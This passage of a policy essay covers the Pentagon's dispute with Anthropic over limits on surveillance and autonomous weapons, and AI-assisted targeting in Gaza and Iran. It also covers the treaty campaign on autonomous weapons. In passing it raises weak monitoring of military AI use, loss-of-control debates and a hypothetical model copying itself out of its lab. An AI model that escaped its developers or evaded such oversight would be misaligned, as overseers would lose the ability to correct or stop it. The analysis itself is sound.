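The department's own formula, which permits any lawful use, adds no limit beyond its existing duties, since it must obey the law whatever its suppliers write. If Congress or the courts changed the law, the permitted uses would change too, without any new negotiation. The department's main rules on autonomous weapons are in a directive that the department can rewrite on its own.

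Existing law can also fail to cover a practice that AI makes possible. Anthropic told the department that AI changes surveillance "in ways that existing law was not written to address." American agencies can, for example, buy people's location records from data brokers without a warrant. When analysts had to go through such records by hand, most people were protected because analysts did not have time to examine everyone's. A model that can combine the records with other purchased data on millions of people removes that protection without any change in the law.

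In a classified program, the Pentagon's own lawyers initially decide what is lawful. A lawful-use standard works best for uses that the law clearly forbids, where a supplier's own limit is least needed.

### Who should decide

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military." He argued that the president and the American people should decide what the armed forces do, "not unelected tech executives." This principle has considerable merit, because voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and another supplier might set worse conditions. The owner of a satellite network could, for instance, refuse to let the army use it to defend an ally he disliked.

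Anthropic replied that it had never wanted a role in operational decisions, and that its exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas." It had not objected to particular operations, and it offered to help the department move to another supplier. The best evidence against this reply is Michael's account of a meeting on December 4, 2025, in which he said Anthropic's leaders told him the department would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. Granting exceptions this way would have made the limits more flexible, but it would also have given a company executive a say in the middle of an operation, and so interfered more than a limit without exceptions.

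The department had also said it did not intend to use Claude for the two purposes, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, accepting the limits would have changed little in practice. The department could reply that no army should have to argue with a supplier over whether an operation counts as "mass" surveillance or a weapon as "fully" autonomous.

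That is a good reason to buy a different model, but not to stop a defense contractor from using Claude in unrelated commercial work. Lin stressed that the department was free to choose its supplier. The appeal to democracy is also weakened because the demand for "any lawful use" came from a secretary's memorandum, not a vote in Congress.

### Why a contract cannot replace a law

Anthropic could withdraw its limits as easily as Amazon and Microsoft could withdraw their promises on facial recognition. It had already dropped most of its other restrictions during the negotiations. A contract also binds only the parties that sign it, so the Pentagon could replace Claude with a rival's model. The people the limits were meant to protect were not parties to the contract and could not have sued to enforce it.

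They might never have learned of a violation, and Anthropic might not have either, because it could not see what officials asked Claude to do. The version of Claude for national-security users recorded risk scores for their requests, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the safeguard could not block anything. The limits therefore depended entirely on the department keeping its word. Even the terms of such deals can be hard to discover. The Intercept had to sue for the records behind *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026).

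Someone can accept the company's position without thinking a contract is enough. In a January essay, Amodei had called for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI within democracies, and Anthropic's point that existing law was not written for AI surveillance is an argument for new law. In the meantime, a supplier can refuse to sell for a purpose that legislators have not yet considered. Anthropic's refusal at least forced the department to state its demand in public, where voters and members of Congress could object to it.

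A statute containing the same two limits would also bind OpenAI, Google and xAI, so the department could not avoid them by changing suppliers. The statute could also give a court or an independent inspector access to the records that Anthropic never saw. But Congress would have to pass it over the objections of the department, which refused to accept those limits from one company and would very likely ask for a national-security exemption.

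## AI-assisted military targeting

Most proposed red lines, like Anthropic's limit on fully autonomous weapons, do not cover decision-support systems that suggest targets for an officer to approve. The best-known of these systems are three that Israel reportedly used in Gaza after the Hamas-led attack of October 7, 2023.

### From surveillance data to an approved strike

Much of what outsiders know about these systems comes from *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation by +972 Magazine and the news site Local Call. Its sources are six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who worked with AI targeting during the war. The Israeli military disputes much of what they said.

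The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposed buildings to bomb, and did so "almost automatically", according to an earlier +972 report cited by The Conversation. Lavender listed people, and Where's Daddy? tracked them and alerted officers when they entered their family homes.

According to the officers, Lavender used data from the mass surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. Its developers trained it on information about known members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad to look for the same characteristics in everyone else. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, suggests characteristics that a machine like this could use, such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months. Lavender gave almost every resident a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant.

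People set the cutoff score above which someone became a potential target. The list grew and shrank as they moved the cutoff, and at its peak it had about 37,000 names. A senior officer, whom the article calls B., said they lowered the cutoff on days when they had run out of targets. When they defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the list began to include police officers and civil defense workers.

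About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's names by hand and found 90 percent of them correct. The army then let officers adopt the lists without examining the evidence behind each name. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each junior suspect, long enough to check that the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. That check could not catch errors that arose when a militant had given his phone to a son or brother, which B. described as common.

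Once the person was at home, the air force could bomb the house. Three officers said the army used only unguided bombs on junior suspects, to save more expensive bombs. Two said that in the first weeks it permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior suspect.

At 20 seconds a name, one officer could approve all 37,000 in just over five 40-hour weeks. If one name in ten was wrong, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake, although this is not an estimate of how many of them the army killed. The real error rate may have been higher, because the article says the check measured affiliation with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's civilian government, and because a lower cutoff would have let in more doubtful names. Someone who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included civil defense workers, which made the software more likely to select civilians.

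### The Israeli denials

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told the Guardian that they do not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. They called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack. They said analysts had to verify every target independently, and commanders had to weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike. They also denied having any policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes.

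The first denial is hard to reconcile with a lecture that the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI center gave in Tel Aviv in 2023. In footage obtained by +972 Magazine, he described software that learns from lists of known militants and rates other Palestinians by how closely they resemble them. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, adding that people make the final decision.

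The evidence for the 20-second approvals is weaker, because it comes from unnamed officers whose statements Fortune (2024) could not verify. But the officers were describing their own conduct, and some defended it, including one who argued that a junior militant was not worth an analyst's time, so they were not all trying to discredit the army. Both accounts could be true, since officers under pressure may skip a check their orders require. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a legal analysis of the two accounts, notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

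*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, concludes that Israel used AI tools more for speed than for accuracy. It adds that nobody can fully judge the reports about these tools unless the IDF gives outsiders access to its systems. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza and found that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, which put Israeli forces at risk of violating the laws of war.

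### The war in Iran

The United States used similar software on a large scale when it attacked Iran at the end of February 2026. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the Maven Smart System helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as they could have managed before. Palantir built Maven, which puts satellite images, drone video, radar and other intelligence on one map. Image-recognition models mark possible targets with a yellow box. The user can then select a target, compare available aircraft and other weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and order the attack in the same program.

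CSIS argues that Maven can speed up decisions without making them less rigorous, because people check the labels AI produces. Its best evidence is a series of army exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which about 20 people using Maven matched the output of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000. The exercises did not measure mistakes. Maven's founding director, Drew Cukor, recalled that before such technology, analysts spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it. By that rough estimate, the 2,000 did as much analysis as 60 full-time analysts. Even if software did all the gathering, a team of 20 could do only a third as much human analysis per target.

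A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but officers could have had longer to consider each because much of the checking can happen before a war starts. According to Defense One (2026), intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets and lists of buildings, such as schools, that nobody may strike, and a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences. Pentagon policy still requires people to select every target, but Admiral Charles Cooper of Central Command said that AI helps his planners do hours or days of work in seconds.

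Two sources confirmed to CBS News that the U.S. military used Anthropic's model, Claude, in the attack on Iran (*Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military*). Another source said Claude's main task was to sift through large numbers of intelligence reports. The Brennan Center, a legal research institute, describes reports of a larger role for AI in general, including recommending hundreds of targets, ranking them and assessing whether an attack would be legal. The Pentagon has not said exactly how it used Claude.

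By April 8, the White House had counted more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days, all of which it considered legitimate. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that journalists documented the destruction of civilian facilities and that critics blamed overreliance on AI. The strike on the school in Minab became the main example. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, quotes no official finding that AI selected the school, but a Ukrainian drone developer saw a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare in the strike.

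NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* reports that the leading members of the House Armed Services Committee had no clear picture of AI's role in the war. The committee's chair, Mike Rogers, said his plate was full and he was not looking for that kind of detail. There is therefore good evidence of the scale of AI-assisted targeting in Iran, but poor evidence of how well humans reviewed it.

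### What the focus on CBRN weapons leaves out

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute and Meredith Whittaker of Signal had warned about such uses more than a year earlier in *Mind the Gap* (2024). They argued that the debate on AI and national security had focused on whether models could help someone build CBRN weapons. They called that danger hypothetical and said the focus on it had hidden how armies were already using AI for intelligence, surveillance and targeting.

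They argued that this focus led governments to choose the wrong controls, namely compute thresholds and limits on publishing a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works). Neither would stop an army from building a small specialized model or adapting a commercial one. They also pointed out that companies train commercial models on data containing personal information, some of it scraped from the internet and some bought from data brokers. Attackers can extract part of that data by querying a model, even without its weights. A commercial model could therefore connect information people gave an app or website with an army's list of targets. They recommended addressing the personal information in training data, and said military AI might need to be kept separate from commercial models.

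Claude's use in Iran confirms the general warning, because a commercial model became part of a targeting process. The argument about personal data has less support. Claude reportedly sifted intelligence that the military already had, and Lavender, which Khlaaf and colleagues acknowledge is not a general-purpose model, used Israel's own surveillance. Removing personal information from a company's training data would not have changed either case. The more likely danger is that an army feeds purchased or intercepted data into a model that is good at combining it. A case in which someone identified a target from information that a commercial model had memorized would be better evidence for their argument.

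Khlaaf and colleagues also do not show that fear of CBRN weapons caused the neglect. European governments, for example, had other reasons for keeping military uses out of the AI Act.

### Safety terms with looser meanings

Khlaaf and West argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that AI companies have also weakened the standards by which armies judge such systems. Nuclear plant engineers start from a risk threshold, the level of risk above which someone must act. Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer who pioneered this kind of analysis, thought experts should measure a risk but society should decide how much of it to accept. Khlaaf and West object that AI companies now do both, and justify looser limits with an arms race against China and speculation about extinction.

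One of their examples is the "safety case," which traditionally means an evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific environment. In its safety framework, Google DeepMind instead uses it to set the target that safeguards should meet. Another example is "red-teaming," which in cybersecurity means staging an attack to test whether an organization can detect and respond to it. AI companies use the term for probing a model for harmful outputs, which reveals little about whether the model can tell a tank from a tractor in fog. An officer who reads that a model has a safety case and has been red-teamed may assume that it meets a military standard.

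On the industrial safety scale that Khlaaf and West reproduce, a safety function may fail at most once in 10,000 times at the strictest level and once in ten at the loosest. Lavender's reported error rate would barely meet the loosest level. The comparison is rough, because the scale measures whether a protective system works when needed, not whether software identifies the right person. But if the officers' account is correct, the Israeli army decided that one error in ten was acceptable, and the public had no say in the decision.

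Khlaaf and West give no example of an army approving a targeting system because of a company's safety case. They do describe a Pentagon task force that assessed AI models' general capabilities instead of their fitness for a particular military job, and that was followed by a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". Officials who wanted AI quickly might have chosen this approach whatever words the companies used. The Israeli officers attributed their army's lower standards to the shock of October 7 and the demand for more targets, which are unrelated to AI companies' vocabulary.

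### What critics asked for in 2026

On June 15, 2026, a coalition called on states and companies to stop using AI in the military "kill chain," the steps from finding a target to striking it, according to CADE's *Rights groups call for halt to AI use in military* (2026). Access Now wrote the coalition's *Joint statement on AI in warfare* with Amnesty International. It lists 137 organizations and 165 individuals as signatories, and many of the individuals work for Google or OpenAI. AlgorithmWatch and European Digital Rights also signed. None of these four organizations appears on the Global Call for AI Red Lines, but their support for this statement shows that they are evidently willing to campaign for prohibitions, though not necessarily the same ones.

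The signatories want states to halt the use of AI in targeting and disclose how they use it in war. They want companies to stop selling decision-support systems for targeting people, and to withhold general-purpose models from other military decisions until meaningful human control and real accountability are possible. They reject a "human in the loop" as a solution because a person who reviews suggestions at high speed can end up approving them without scrutiny.

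The demand to states, taken literally, would also stop an army from using AI to spot a missile launcher in an empty desert. A ban on software that lists people as targets would be easier to defend, since the worst errors in the Gaza account came from mistaking civilians for fighters.

Privacy International's *Time to address the human rights implications of AI in the military domain* (2026) recommends a moratorium on AI for the use of force, including decision support, until international rules and effective safeguards exist. It argues that states should not be able to avoid regulation simply by citing defense or national security, and that they should have to show that each system is lawful, necessary, proportionate and subject to independent oversight. Governments may be more willing to agree to a moratorium that can be lifted once these conditions are met, but they would also be tempted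 to declare their own safeguards effective.

AI Now Institute's *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain with Airwars* (2026) presents a visual project on how AI is changing every aspect of warfare, made with Airwars, an organization that records civilian harm in wars. Its broad scope is a useful correction to a debate that concentrates on the final decision to fire, because in the Gaza account most of the mistakes occurred much earlier, when someone chose the training data, set the cutoff or linked a phone to the wrong man.

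### Why the proposed bans miss these systems

A ban on autonomous weapons does not apply when a person approves each strike, even if the approval takes 20 seconds. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarizes an investigation by The Intercept and Airwars, notes that Maven would fall outside the definition under discussion at the UN for the same reason.

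A ban on loss of control does not apply either, because commanders kept control of Lavender. By the officers' account, it worked as commanders wanted, and they could change its cutoff or stop using it. One officer said the mass bombing of junior suspects ended after a week or two, mainly because the army wanted to save bombs.

A ban on mass surveillance comes closer to covering AI-assisted targeting, because Lavender needed data on nearly the whole population of Gaza. But the AI Act excludes military uses, and Anthropic's limit on surveillance did not protect foreigners abroad.

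Lawmakers could close the gap by regulating the approval itself. They could prohibit any attack on a person whose name came from software unless an officer had examined the underlying evidence, and require the army to record what the officer examined and for how long. The practice B. described would violate such a rule. Outsiders would still need secret records to enforce it, but a military court or an inspector with a security clearance could have access to them.

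### Whether the laws of war are enough

The laws of war already prohibit much of what the officers described. Armies must distinguish fighters from civilians, verify targets as far as feasible, and refrain from attacks expected to cause excessive civilian harm compared with the military advantage. Laurent Gisel, a legal expert at the International Committee of the Red Cross, told Gault (2026), in *AI Is Already 'Amplifying the Destruction' of War*, that these laws apply to past, present and future weapons. A standard allowance of 15 or 20 civilian deaths per junior suspect would be very hard to justify under these laws, because commanders have to weigh each attack separately. The IDF accepts that rule and says it complies.

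But the law does not specify how long an officer must examine a name or what error rate is tolerable. It also judges commanders by what they knew before the strike, so one who relied on software with a 90 percent success rate could claim to have acted reasonably. A specific rule would make it easier to prove a violation. Gisel himself thinks armies need more limits on systems that take people out of the decision. He points out that people tend to trust machines more when they are tired, stressed and in a hurry, as soldiers often are.

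### Better information and more targets

Supporters of AI targeting say that better information spares civilians. Bot Mutiny reports that Palantir called Maven's technology critical to protecting civilians in war. RUSI accepts that AI could make targeting more precise. B. said he trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. An analyst who sees every camera feed on one map could also notice a family they would otherwise have missed.

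The longest available record does not show such an improvement. Airwars recorded 64 alleged American strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in Somalia in the two years before Maven's image recognition arrived there in December 2017, and 153 strikes and at least 79 deaths in the next two years. The share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians also rose, from about one in seven to more than one in five. However, shortly before Maven arrived, the Trump administration had loosened the rules for strikes in part of the country, and officers lower in the chain of command could now approve them. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so outsiders cannot separate the effect of Maven from that of the looser rules. The software has also improved a great deal since then.

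During the 2019 American raid in Syria on the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander ordered an attack. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, recounts the story of Barakat, one of the men inside, who said they were farm laborers on their way home. He lost an arm, and his two friends died. The US military rejected his claim. If Barakat is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle but did not show the commander who was in it, a problem that better software may not solve.

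An army can also kill more people even as its targeting becomes more accurate. If AI halved the share of mistaken strikes but let an army hit ten times as many targets, the army would make five times as many mistakes. In Gaza, humans decided to target junior militants, bomb them at home and accept so many civilian deaths. But B. said the army had not routinely tracked junior militants before the war, so it could hardly have carried out that policy on such a scale without software like Lavender.

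### CBRN weapons also kill civilians

People who worry about CBRN weapons can reply that these threaten civilians too, and that a single engineered pandemic could kill far more of them than every strike in Gaza and Iran combined. Khlaaf and colleagues call the danger hypothetical, but that is a weak objection because the point of prevention is to act before the first attack. This is a good reason to keep CBRN safeguards, but they don't stop a model from being used in targeting, for example to summarize intercepted calls for an officer who is choosing whom to bomb.

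Companies also have a commercial reason to treat the two dangers differently. Blocking help with biological weapons costs them almost no legitimate business, but armies will pay a great deal for help with targeting. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic from its systems over two limits that still allowed Claude to help choose targets. A company that accepted the joint statement's demands would also have to refuse to help choose targets.

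## The campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons

Since 2013, a coalition called Stop Killer Robots has campaigned for a treaty on weapons that choose and attack targets without anyone approving the strike. It has got further than any other campaign for an AI red line: a UN forum is working on the subject, and most governments support a treaty. The EU's AI Act exempts military uses, but a weapons treaty cannot, because it would have nothing left to regulate. In November 2026, however, Russia and the United States kept the majority from opening negotiations.

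### From 2013 to the 2026 vote

Human Rights Watch and other organizations launched the coalition in London. A year later, governments began to discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. The CCW is a framework with five protocols, each of which sets rules for one category of weapon, such as blinding lasers (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Campaigners want a sixth protocol to cover autonomous weapons.

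AI researchers joined the campaign in July 2015 with an open letter, which thousands of them eventually signed. They called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control." Their main fear was that such weapons would be cheap to mass-produce and would soon reach terrorists and dictators. They also worried that the weapons would damage AI's reputation and provoke a public backlash against the field, but they did not mention machines turning on their makers.

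Progress at the CCW was slow. In 2023 its parties told a group of government experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument," without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The Netherlands, which chaired the group, drafted a text and revised it from session to session. In September 2025, Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the text was good enough to start negotiations. A year later, more than 70 countries held that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

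The UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough, moved faster. It passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, and another a year later by 166 to 3. On October 29, 2026, its disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to call on the CCW to "advance to negotiations." *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) lists the five opponents as the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea. The United States had voted for the 2023 resolution. China, Britain and France did not oppose the 2026 call, but even a yes vote commits a government to very little, because the CCW can ignore the result.

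### Ban some weapons and regulate the rest

The early campaign demanded a complete ban. Most supporters of a treaty now want a two-part agreement, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) set out in 2021. It would ban autonomous weapons that attack people and those whose effects the user cannot sufficiently predict. It would restrict all other autonomous weapons, for example by limiting what they may attack, where and for how long, and by requiring someone to supervise them.

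The second part is there because some autonomous weapons are old and fairly uncontroversial. Warships carry automatic guns that shoot down incoming missiles, often too fast for a sailor to approve each shot. Under the proposal, a navy could keep such a gun as long as it fired only at missiles and the crew could switch it off, but an army could not send out a drone to search a town for people carrying rifles.

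Some governments favor a weaker first part that would ban only weapons no army could use without breaking the laws of war. Those weapons are already illegal, so the ban would mainly clarify the law. The two versions differ greatly, and governments have not agreed on which to adopt. In October 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama jointly proposed negotiating a protocol within a year, but their proposal did not name any weapons to prohibit.

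They have not settled what human control means either. Article 36, a British organization in the coalition, introduced "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. By its account, the person in charge must have a predictable weapon, accurate information about the target and its surroundings, and enough time to make a judgment, and must be accountable for the result. Someone who approves a target without knowing anything about it, as Israeli officers reportedly did in Gaza, does not have meaningful control. But the term does not specify how much information or time is enough. The Pentagon instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment," which leaves it free to decide that the appropriate level for some weapons is low.

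### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On July 6, 2026, Russian drones attacked a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians: 19-year-old Tetiana Bubynets, Oleksiy Svirin and Roman Karpiy. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) describes these as the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone of this kind. A UN panel had earlier reported that autonomous drones hunted retreating fighters in Libya in 2020, but it did not say whether they killed anyone.

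Most of what is known about the July strike comes from a New York Times investigation. According to the summary in Meduza's *NYT* (2026), an operator programs the drone to fly to a place such as a gas station, and it navigates using stored images of the terrain. Near the end of the flight, it picks its own target, such as a propane tank, which its software is trained to recognize. Investigators believe a small Nvidia computer costing a few hundred dollars makes the choice. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) notes that Nvidia does not sell the computer in Russia, but resellers offer it.

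The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and none of the group of about six sent out radio signals. This is good evidence that nobody was steering them, but weaker evidence that they chose targets, since a drone flying to fixed coordinates needs no radio either. The claim that they chose targets depends on the code in the computer, which Ukrainian experts said showed what the drone had been trained to attack. Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, but the article did not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three civilians. The investigators' account is detailed and plausible, but they all came from Ukraine, which is at war with Russia, so it needs independent confirmation.

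In *Faster, not wiser*, Moffett (2026) writes that a Russian drone miscalculated its path to some fuel canisters and exploded near people running for shelter. He argues that treating all fuel canisters as targets is probably a war crime, even though the civilians were not the target. If he is right, existing law already forbids what Russia did.

The strike is also an awkward example for the campaign, because a ban on weapons that attack people would not clearly cover a drone that looks for propane tanks. The ban on unpredictable weapons might cover it. If not, a rule in the second part of the proposal would prohibit using the drone against a gas station, because it limits autonomous weapons to military objects, such as radars or armored vehicles.

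The day after the Times published its investigation, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric jointly called for immediate negotiations on a binding treaty. Louis (2026), in *UN, Red Cross heads warn autonomous weapons poised to cross*, quotes their warning that the world was close to crossing a "moral red line: the autonomous targeting of humans by machines." *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (ABC News, 2026) reports that they demanded the two-part approach of bans and restrictions. They had made a joint appeal in 2023 and set 2026 as the deadline, but *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons* (The Brussels Times, 2026) notes that no action had followed.

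Ukraine's former defense minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said its forces were also testing AI systems in Russian-annexed Crimea that select targets independently, though there are no reports of deaths from those tests. A drone that needs no radio link is immune to radio jamming, so both armies have a strong reason to want one. A treaty would therefore restrict Ukraine, which is defending itself against invasion, as well as Russia.

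### Five days in Geneva

The CCW's 128 parties met for their Review Conference on November 16. They decide by consensus, which in practice gives each a veto. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, had proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028.

The conference began with a procedural fight when Russia blocked the agenda on Monday. Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, had reported that diplomats expected Russia to object to letting observers such as the European Union speak. Support for a treaty was nevertheless high. At the mid-point, the Stop Killer Robots coalition announced in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* that 98 countries supported a treaty, which is more than three-quarters of the CCW's membership if all of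 them are parties.

Delegates then spent the rest of the week weakening the text behind closed doors. Løvold (2026) reconstructs the successive versions in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Four of them show how much the supporters gave up.

| Version | What the parties would do | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Schialer's proposal, October | Negotiate | A draft protocol by 2028 |
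| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol," mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 a.m. | Negotiate by consensus | An instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 a.m. | Elaborate by consensus | An instrument with no settled legal status |

The change from "negotiate" to "elaborate" matters because governments that negotiate a protocol have agreed to make law, while governments that elaborate an instrument could finish with a list of good practices. Russia reportedly objected to the verb and to the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions," which would at least have guaranteed that the talks dealt with bans. By then, supporters had already given up the promise of a binding treaty in the hope of keeping Russia and the United States on board.

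The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) presents the outcome more favorably. The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, said the parties would spend the next two years drafting an international instrument and would have to work out which weapons to ban and which to regulate. Bans can therefore still come up, even without the phrase, though any party can refuse them again in 2028.

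Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots had said that states should reject a mandate without a specified outcome as "a meaningless waste of resources." States adopted much the kind of mandate it had opposed. Human Rights Watch, which had warned in its *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that failure would leave civilians dangerously exposed, called the result disappointing. Three days later, Spoljaric argued in a speech to the UN Security Council that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities beyond the limits of human control (ICRC, 2026).

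### The Russian and American positions

Russia and the United States have both said they prefer open-ended discussions to negotiations, and voluntary guidelines to a protocol. They have long argued that the existing laws of war cover autonomous weapons. The Zaporizhzhia strike gives this argument some support, since Moffett called it a probable war crime under existing law. There is also a reasonable worry that a badly drafted ban would outlaw defensive weapons or weapons more precise than the ones they replace.

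But a treaty, like a ban on police cameras, would settle in advance questions that courts now have to decide only after harm has occurred. The objection about defensive weapons is also a reason to negotiate carefully, and the two-part proposal already largely addresses it.

Løvold holds both the United States and Russia responsible for weakening the text in Geneva, but the last refusals he describes came from Russia. The Russian delegation reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. It is hard to tell how far the United States would have gone on its own, because Russia's veto made an American one unnecessary. Løvold writes for Lex International and openly favors a treaty, and there is no public record of the decisive meetings to check his account against.

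The American position is at least consistent with the Pentagon's decision in early 2026 to cut off Anthropic rather than accept a contract that ruled out fully autonomous weapons. Because the US government had refused this limit in a supplier's contract, it was unlikely to accept it in a treaty sought by 127 other countries.

### Compared with the campaigns on loss of control

Both kinds of campaign ask for human control over AI, but they would ban different things. A weapons treaty would cover products used to attack people or objects, but not a model that copied itself out of a company's laboratory. Like the EU's ban on nudification tools, the treaty would describe what a machine does but place the duties on others, in this case states. It might not settle who is responsible for a death that no operator chose. The campaigns on loss of control are mainly concerned with the most capable models,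 and no capability or compute threshold would cover the cheap computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone.

"Human control" also means judgment over a particular attack in the weapons debate and the ability to correct or shut down a system in the debate over catastrophic AI risk. Nobody had either kind of control over the drone after launch, but it posed no risk of takeover because it destroys itself at the end of a short flight. Commanders could always switch off Israel's Lavender software, but officers reportedly used little judgment. A government could therefore promise "human control" in one sense and do nothing about the other, which is a risk for broad declarations such as Britain's proposed Manchester Compact.

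The coalitions only partly overlap. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International are not on the Global Call's list, but both belong to Stop Killer Robots. Besides its material on weapons, Stop Killer Robots has pages on race, gender and "digital dehumanisation," its term for technology that reduces people's value. On autonomous weapons, the large rights groups campaign for the same ban as people who also fear catastrophe, probably because the ban would protect people from state violence.

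The weapons campaign has had a forum with specialized diplomats since 2014, but its opponents have a veto there. The campaigns on loss of control have no treaty body, so they move between summits, the General Assembly and voluntary declarations. Their work has had less continuity as a result, but they are free to choose a forum that can decide by majority.

### The Future of Life Institute's double role

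The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit whose president is the physicist Max Tegmark, works in both campaigns. It organized the 2015 researchers' letter and the 2023 letter that called for a pause in AI development. In 2017, it released *Slaughterbots*, a short film about swarms of tiny drones that identify people by their faces and kill them.

The institute was still working on weapons in autumn 2026, when extinction dominated the news about AI. In October it published a poll in which 94 percent of British respondents supported an international treaty to control the use of AI weapons, with similar results in France and Germany. The question was broad enough that people who wanted very different treaties could all say yes, and the institute had an interest in the answer. Tegmark called the outcome of the Review Conference "an empty agreement that will drag out discussions for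 years."

The institute's record counts against the diversion claim, but only for that one organization. It took up the issue of autonomous weapons eight years before its pause letter and did not drop it afterward. The wider campaign also grew. In the year to September 2026, the number of countries ready to negotiate on the expert group's text rose from 42 to more than 70. But the drone strike may explain some of that growth, and nobody can tell how many more countries would have joined if their diplomats had heard less about extinction.

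The institute brings prominent scientists and money for polls and films to the campaign, but its double role can also create distrust. An official who thinks an AI takeover is far-fetched may also doubt what the institute says about drones, and critics of catastrophe talk could suspect it of using a popular cause to build support for an unpopular one. The 2015 letter is good evidence against that suspicion, because its arguments are about arms races, terrorists and dictators, and apply whether or not AI ever escapes human control.

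### A precedent for wider red lines

The weapons campaign shows campaigners for other AI red lines how to build a majority. It turned a vague demand into a two-part proposal that many governments could support, and it gave them a shared phrase, "meaningful human control", before they agreed on what it meant. The campaign is a much less encouraging precedent for speed. It took 13 years to obtain a promise of further work, while the Global Call for AI Red Lines gave governments about 15 months to agree on a set of bans.

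The blinding-laser protocol of 1995 is a better precedent for banning a weapon before it does harm. After the United States dropped its opposition, CCW parties adopted the protocol by consensus, before such lasers were widely used. Armies lost little, because the protocol let them keep lasers for measuring distances and guiding bombs. Løvold notes that the CCW has not produced a new protocol since the 2003 one on explosives left behind after a war.

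This suggests that consensus can produce a red line when the major powers have little use for what it forbids. A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons may meet that condition, since the United States and China have already accepted the principle. A ban on autonomous drones does not, and neither does a ban on self-improving AI, which companies and governments expect to give them a large advantage over rivals.

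### Science-fiction imagery

The coalition named itself after the killer robots of films. Journalists picked up the name, and Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026) combines it with the campaigners' warning of an "Oppenheimer moment." The name very probably attracts more attention than the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems" would, but it is unclear whether it changes any votes at the UN.

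The obvious danger is that people picture a walking machine from the distant future. Louis reported the August appeal alongside news that China was developing robot soldiers, although the weapon that had just killed three people was a cheap drone with a small computer. Governments can exploit this picture by supporting a ban on autonomous weapons while defining them so narrowly that the ban covers nothing they already have. For years, British military doctrine reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that could understand a commander's higher-level intent, a standard no existing weapon met.

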